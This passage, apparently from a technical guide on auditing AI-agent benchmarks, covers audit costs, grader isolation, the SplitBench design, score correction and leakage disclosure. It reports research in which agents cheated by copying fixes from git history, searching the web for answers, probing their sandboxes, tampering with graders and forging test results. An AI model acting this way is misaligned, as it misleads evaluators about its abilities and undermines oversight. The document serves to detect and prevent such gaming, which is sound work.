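| Total | | $3,080–4,080 |

If the reviewers find no use of a leak, and the whole process catches 80% of cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that this agent's rate of leak use is no higher than about 1.9%. If they find some, Mohl and colleagues calculate that 200 transcripts are enough to estimate a rate below 10% to within five percentage points. But one run is not enough to establish that an agent doesn't use a leak on a particular task. If it uses one in one attempt out of five, a single run will miss it 80% of the time.

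The plan does not cover contamination. Forty new tasks at four hours each would add $9,600, more than twice the cost of everything else. If the agent passes about 70% of tasks, the standard error of the gap in pass rate between old and new tasks is √(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/200 + 1/40)), or 7.9 percentage points. Chance alone could produce a gap of 15 points, so even with these tasks we would detect only severe contamination.

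### What to cut when money is short

The auditor can first reduce the work by using language models to analyse only the runs on tasks where the static audit found a path. In the example, this halves the number of runs that need the full analysis. The auditor can still apply BenchShield's quick check of the event records to every run, since it needs no model, but can no longer claim to have looked for tricks hidden in the submitted files of the other 100 runs.

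Running the agent on a random sample of 75 tasks reduces the cost of the recorded runs further, to $375–750. If the process can catch 80% of cases and finds none in the sample, the auditor can still rule out a rate above 5%. If it finds some, the auditor cannot tell which of the other 125 results to distrust. The sample has to be random because the auditor could infer little about the rest from a sample of the most suspicious tasks.

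With only the static audit and its review, an auditor can report which leakage paths are open, but not whether any agent used them or whether a published score is too high. Findings from recorded runs alone apply only to the agent that was recorded, so the next model needs a new audit. If only one method is possible, the static audit is more useful to a benchmark's developer, and the runs are more useful to someone judging a particular score.

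Switching to a cheaper static tool such as Auto Benchmark Audit would save little. It costs about $0.60 per task, or $120 for the whole benchmark, but someone would have to rewrite its instructions to look for leaks and then test the new instructions.

Human review is the worst step to cut back on. In the example, about 5 of the 22 runs that BenchShield flags are honest, so an auditor who disqualified all 22 without reviewing them would be wrong more than a fifth of the time. The auditor would also have no verdict on the 19 undecided runs.

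## Repairing the evaluation and correcting its scores

Disqualifying the runs that used a leak doesn't stop the next agent from using it. If an agent copied the login fix from the git history, the developer has to remove the later versions from the container, run the agent again and replace the published score. The repair may still leave another way to find the fix, though, and the accuracy of the corrected score depends on the method used to produce it.

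### What isolation removes

Zheng and colleagues estimated how many leaks each of six common measures would have closed on its own. They reviewed 419 recorded episodes of cheating from 178 task packages and judged, without rerunning any agents, whether each measure would have made the agent's route impossible. A package counted as repaired on one of their conditions only if the measure blocked every episode that had broken that condition. Conditions I1 to I4 cover what the agent can see, what it can control, what it hands in and where the score comes from.

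| Measure, used alone | Share of exposed packages it repaired |
|---|---|
| Running the grader in a separate environment | 82–95% on I1 to I4 |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Most of the same gain on I1 |
| Making the task files read-only | A third on I2 |
| Giving the agent an ordinary user account | About half on I1 and I2 |
| Restricting system calls and container privileges | 2% |
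| Blocking the network | 2% |

Hiding the grader's files is much simpler than moving the grader, yet it gives most of the improvement on I1, so most of the exposed answers must have been files in the agent's own container.

No measure had any effect on I5 or I7, which fail when a crash counts as a pass or when a test accepts inadequate work. Moving a grader to a new container doesn't fix these faults, so someone has to rewrite the grader's rules. A separate environment also can't stop a trick contained in the permitted file, such as the setting that switched off part of the Lean proof checking.

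Starting each run in a fresh environment repaired nothing in these records, probably because the agents cheated within a single run. It would, however, have stopped the second agent in the login task from reading the first agent's fix.

The 2% for blocking the network also depends on the records, in which nearly all the cheating was local. In the hacking challenges that Kouremetis and colleagues studied, 167 of the runs without a warning involved cheating. Of these, 152 relied entirely on the web, and the other 15 involved probing the agent's own sandbox. Cutting off the web would have ended the cheating in the 152 runs, or 91%, unless the agents had switched to another route.

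Some agents may well have switched from web cheating to probing the sandbox. When Kouremetis and colleagues added their severe warning, the number of runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but the number with probing rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not probed the sandbox before began to do so. A warning is easy to add and worth including, but it doesn't block any route to cheating. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, refuse to count such instructions as a control, because the integrity of a test can't depend on whether the system being tested obeys.

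### Testing a repair by attacking it

Wang and colleagues, who built BenchJack, gave a coding agent the working exploit and the list of flaws for each benchmark, then had it patch the code. The original exploits stopped working on almost every benchmark. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions and wrote new exploits, only four of the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable.

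Wang and colleagues blame the underlying designs. If the agent and the grader share an environment, the agent can still tamper with other files after a patch protects one. A developer who tests the patch only by replaying the old exploit will wrongly conclude that it has worked.

The results were better for AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, which Wang and colleagues consider better designed. After three rounds of patching and renewed attack, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each were hackable, and the figure was zero for WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further exploits in those two, but another attacker might. Claude Code did both the attacking and the patching, so it may have missed the same flaws in both roles. SWE-bench Pro is an odd member of this group, because Wang and colleagues list a shared environment among its major flaws. The distinction between flaws that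 a patch can fix and flaws that require a redesign is probably less sharp than they suggest.

A separate environment may not protect the grader if the agent's code has to run there too. In an experiment cited by Houlamy and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues moved the grader for some Terminal-Bench tasks into a clean container and hardened it repeatedly, but the agent's submitted code still ran beside the tests that decided its score. The strongest attacker that could read the grader succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

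### SplitBench: separating the tests from the verdict

SplitBench, the system that Houlamy and colleagues built, runs the tests in one place and decides the result in another. In the task about the small programming language, where taking every second letter of "abcdef" should give "ace", it works like this:

1. The agent works in its own environment and stops.
2. SplitBench copies out the files the agent changed, but only from folders meant for its work. Running programs and altered system tools stay behind.
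3. SplitBench puts those files into a fresh copy of the original task environment, which has no network access and contains no expected answers.
4. A small program called an adapter runs the agent's code on the test input, "abcdef", and returns whatever comes out.
5. SplitBench checks that the result has the right format and is not too large.
6. A trusted judge outside this environment compares the result with "ace" and decides whether the agent passes. Crashes, timeouts and malformed results all count as failures.
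7. SplitBench destroys the test environment and starts a new one for the next case.

The agent's code can take over the whole test environment, but it can't pass by forging a message that every test passed. The judge checks for a value, so the code has to produce the right one, such as "ace", for an input it has only just received.

This protection is weaker when the right answer is easy to guess. In the login task, both tests expect the program to refuse a login, so code that took over the adapter could report two refusals. Something similar happened in a Terminal-Bench task about a library that should reject text containing line breaks. The attacker left the library unrepaired and replaced the adapter's function with one that checked for a line break and reported a rejection.

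#### How well the converted tasks work

Houlamy and colleagues used coding agents to convert 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, at a median cost of about $10 per task. Most of the other 22 either set a speed target or required something that files can't capture, such as a running service.

Two agents then attempted the converted tasks, and SplitBench and the original grader graded the same files. The two graders agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. Some of the 18 disagreements count in SplitBench's favour. In five, the tests had crashed and the original grader had recorded a pass. In another twelve, the agent had changed the test files or added its own. However, the comparison leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench wrongly refused to grade because of an error in two conversions.

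Next, Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each task without solving it. The model could read the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of the 168 attempts that the model completed, or 75%. These are the causes of the 42 passes:

| Cause | Passes |
|---|---|
| Weak tests in the original task | 33 |
| Answers already public | 5 |
| Faked implementation | 3 |
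| Error in the conversion | 1 |
| Flaw in SplitBench | 0 |

The conversion error was a comment in the judge's code that stated the expected chess move. Weak tests are the main remaining problem, which is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' figures for I7.

The zero in the last row applies only to the grading design, because Houlamy and colleagues forbade the attacker to break out of its container or attack the network controls. SplitBench was also certain to accept none of the 429 attacks written during the conversions, because they admitted a conversion only if it rejected all of its attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of the same attacks, which is good evidence that these graders are easy to fool.

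Most of the DeepSWE conversions also still rely on the original test program's report of whether existing features work. An agent can't pass by forging that report alone, since the judge checks the new feature separately, but it could break an existing feature and forge the report to hide it.

### Restating the score

The quickest way to correct a score is to count every leaked pass as a failure. Kouremetis and colleagues do this and call the result the solve rate. In their 506 runs without a warning, the pass rate was 41.5%. Removing the 37.1% of passes that showed signs of cheating left 132 passes, a solve rate of 26.1%.

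If the audit caught every cheated pass, 26.1% is a lower bound on the score the agents would have earned honestly. Suppose a fraction q of the cheated passes were on tasks the agent would have solved anyway. Cheated passes make up 15.4% of all runs, so the honest score would be

26.1% + q × 15.4%.

Removing all the cheated passes sets q to 0, and leaving the score unchanged sets it to 1. The score without cheating could even be higher than the original 41.5%, because in another 89 runs the agent cheated and still failed, and it might have passed if it had worked on the task instead.

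A rerun with the path closed gives a better estimate because it measures what agents do without the leak and doesn't require guessing q. The runs with warnings give some idea of the likely result, although the warnings only discouraged searching. With the severe warning, the share of clean passes was 34.4%, 8.3 points higher than without a warning. If the whole gain came from tasks that agents had earlier passed by cheating, q is about 0.54.

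Chance probably doesn't explain the gain. When an agent did not cheat on a task under either of two sets of instructions, its result still differed between them 18.9% of the time. If such changes are independent and equally likely to be gains or losses, their net effect on 506 runs has a standard deviation of √(506 × 0.189), or about 10 passes. This equals 1.9 percentage points, less than a quarter of the gain. A single model's 23 tasks are too few for such a comparison.

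Leaving runs with cheating out of the total could produce a misleading score. If agents cheat mostly on tasks they find hard, removing those runs makes the test easier. Removing only the cheated passes would give 132 out of 428, or 30.8%, and also removing the failed runs with cheating would raise this to 132 out of 339, or 38.9%.

An auditor should rerun every task several times, keeping the model, prompt and time limit the same. If the leak affected only the grading, regrading the saved work may be enough. SplitBench stores the results of every test case so that the judge can reassess them later. However, regrading tends to give a low estimate, because an agent that spent its effort fooling the grader might have solved the task if that hadn't been possible.

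Scores from before and after a repair are not directly comparable. The developer should give the repaired benchmark a new version number and rerun a few older agents on it. Readers can then see how much of a change in scores comes from the repair.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

An auditor who has only a scanner's flags must allow for both false alarms and missed leaks. Let π be the share of passes that used a leak, f the share that the scanner flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity.

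1. The scanner flags a fraction Se of the leaked passes and a fraction 1 − Sp of the clean ones, so f = Se × π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π).
2. Solving for π gives π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an unreliable test.

Suppose an agent passes 60% of its tasks and the scanner flags 25% of those passes. In Mohl and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.84. With those values, π, the leaked share of passes, is 0.09 / 0.54, or about 17%. The corrected score is 60% × (1 − 0.167), or 50%. Removing every flagged pass would give 45%, because many of the flags are false.

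The 50% depends on several assumptions:

- The scanner is as accurate on these passes as it was in that test. If its specificity is really 0.80, only 10% of the passes are leaked and the corrected score is 54%. If it is 0.75, false alarms alone would explain every flag. Sensitivity matters less here. Across its 95% interval, from 0.58 to 0.84, the corrected score varies only from 47% to 52%.
- There are enough passes to measure the flag rate well. With 500 independent tasks and 300 passes, chance variation in the flags alone gives a 95% interval of about 45% to 55% for the corrected score.
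- The agent would have failed every task on which it used the leak. As with the solve rate, this makes the result a low estimate of what the agent could do.

If the scanner flags less than 16% of the passes, the formula gives a negative number, because false alarms alone should produce more flags than that. The agent may have used no leak, or the assumed specificity may be too low. The formula also doesn't show which passes are leaked, so it corrects the total but not the result for any one task.

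An auditor can estimate the number of leaked passes by having people read random samples of the flagged and unflagged passes, without borrowing accuracy figures from another benchmark. Of the 300 passes in the example, 75 have a flag and 225 don't. Suppose people read 40 of each and find leaks in 19 of the flagged passes and 3 of the unflagged ones. The estimate is then 75 × 19/40 + 225 × 3/40 = 52.5 leaked passes, or 17.5% of the total. This takes 80 readings instead of 300, and it reveals leaks that the scanner missed.

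### A one-page leakage statement

Readers can't judge a corrected score unless they know what the auditor checked. For ML-based science, Kapoor and Narayanan propose model info sheets, in which researchers answer 21 questions based on the eight types of leakage. The answers should support three arguments: that the test data stayed separate from training, that every input is legitimate, and that the test cases represent the cases the claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan report that using the sheets would have revealed the errors in all four faulty civil-war papers. This was an easy test, since Kapoor and Narayanan already knew what the errors were.

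A sheet for agents also has to cover what the agent can change, and it has to accompany each score. Angulo and colleagues point out that a benchmark's developers can't promise that no agent will find the answers during a run, because this depends on the run's model, harness and network access. They provide a disclosure form on which authors mark each kind of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. Authors who mark "unknown" should say whether nobody outside the developer could check, nobody did check, or the answer is confidential. The form doesn't cover tampering with the grader, which Angulo and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

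A one-page statement could combine the two approaches. The example below is for an imaginary benchmark of 200 tasks that includes the login task.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can repair a fault in an unfamiliar program without having seen the repair |
| Versions | Benchmark 1.1, with the exact container image, harness, model, prompt, time limit and date |
| Training and selection | Memorised fixes: controlled, because every fix is newer than the model. Selection: not controlled, because the developer chose the best of three scaffolds on these tasks |
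| Privileged state | Controlled: the git history stops before the fix, and the agent has no network access |
| Reward channel | Controlled: a separate environment grades the work, and the agent receives no score |
| Side effects | Unknown: every run has a new container, but nobody has tested whether a marker survives |
| Evidence of use | People read 31 flagged runs of version 1.0 and confirmed 12 leaked passes, all through the git history |
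| Scores | 70% on version 1.0, 64% without the leaked passes, and 68% on a rerun with version 1.1 |

A form can't guarantee that its entries are true. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that nobody can verify an info sheet without the code and data, and that a wrong answer may reassure reviewers. They argue that a precise claim is at least easier to challenge than no claim. In one of their own examples, Angulo and colleagues mark the risk that the agent finds answers during the run as controlled, although nobody monitored whether it could break out of its container. Under their rules the entry should be "unknown", and their checking software flags it.

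#### What developers disclose now

Angulo and colleagues also had two outside reviewers examine company reports and research papers. Of the 38 documents in the final analysis, 13% fully described the harness and the effort allowed, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination on the form. In 21 documents, the system had some way to find answers during the test, but only one of these fully reported how the evaluators controlled this. The reviewers often disagreed about whether this risk applied, so a statement should first establish whether the agent had any way to find answers during the test.

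In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe the benchmark version, harness, model settings, cost and failures. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute part of the gap to the harness category, which doesn't apply to the static benchmarks. But leaving that category out would lower the agent papers' average to 0.36.

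None of the eight papers identified its container image by a digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, and for an auditor this is the most serious omission. Several gave only a tag, a name that the developer can later attach to a different image. An auditor who downloads the image today therefore can't be sure it is the one the agents used.

In this pilot study, one person scored each paper once, so the averages are rough. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They suggest having the harness record these details automatically, which would also fill in much of a leakage statement.

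Audits of the runs themselves are also rare in company reports. Four of the seven companies whose models Kouremetis and colleagues tested evaluate their models' hacking ability, but none of the four says it checked those results for cheating. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 excludes cheated runs from its programming scores but doesn't apply the same check to its hacking scores.

Ganhotra argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail should describe how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require and what the developers did to limit leakage. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail should also include a separate score for that part. That score needs careful interpretation, because the cleaner tasks may be easier or harder than the others.

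To calculate a second score, outsiders need to know which tasks are faulty. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI did not publish the task-by-task labels from its audit of SWE-bench Pro, so other developers can't use its findings to recalculate their own scores. Ganhotra wants the same disclosure for companies' internal benchmarks, where outsiders can check even less. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark without disclosing the tasks or how it had vetted them.
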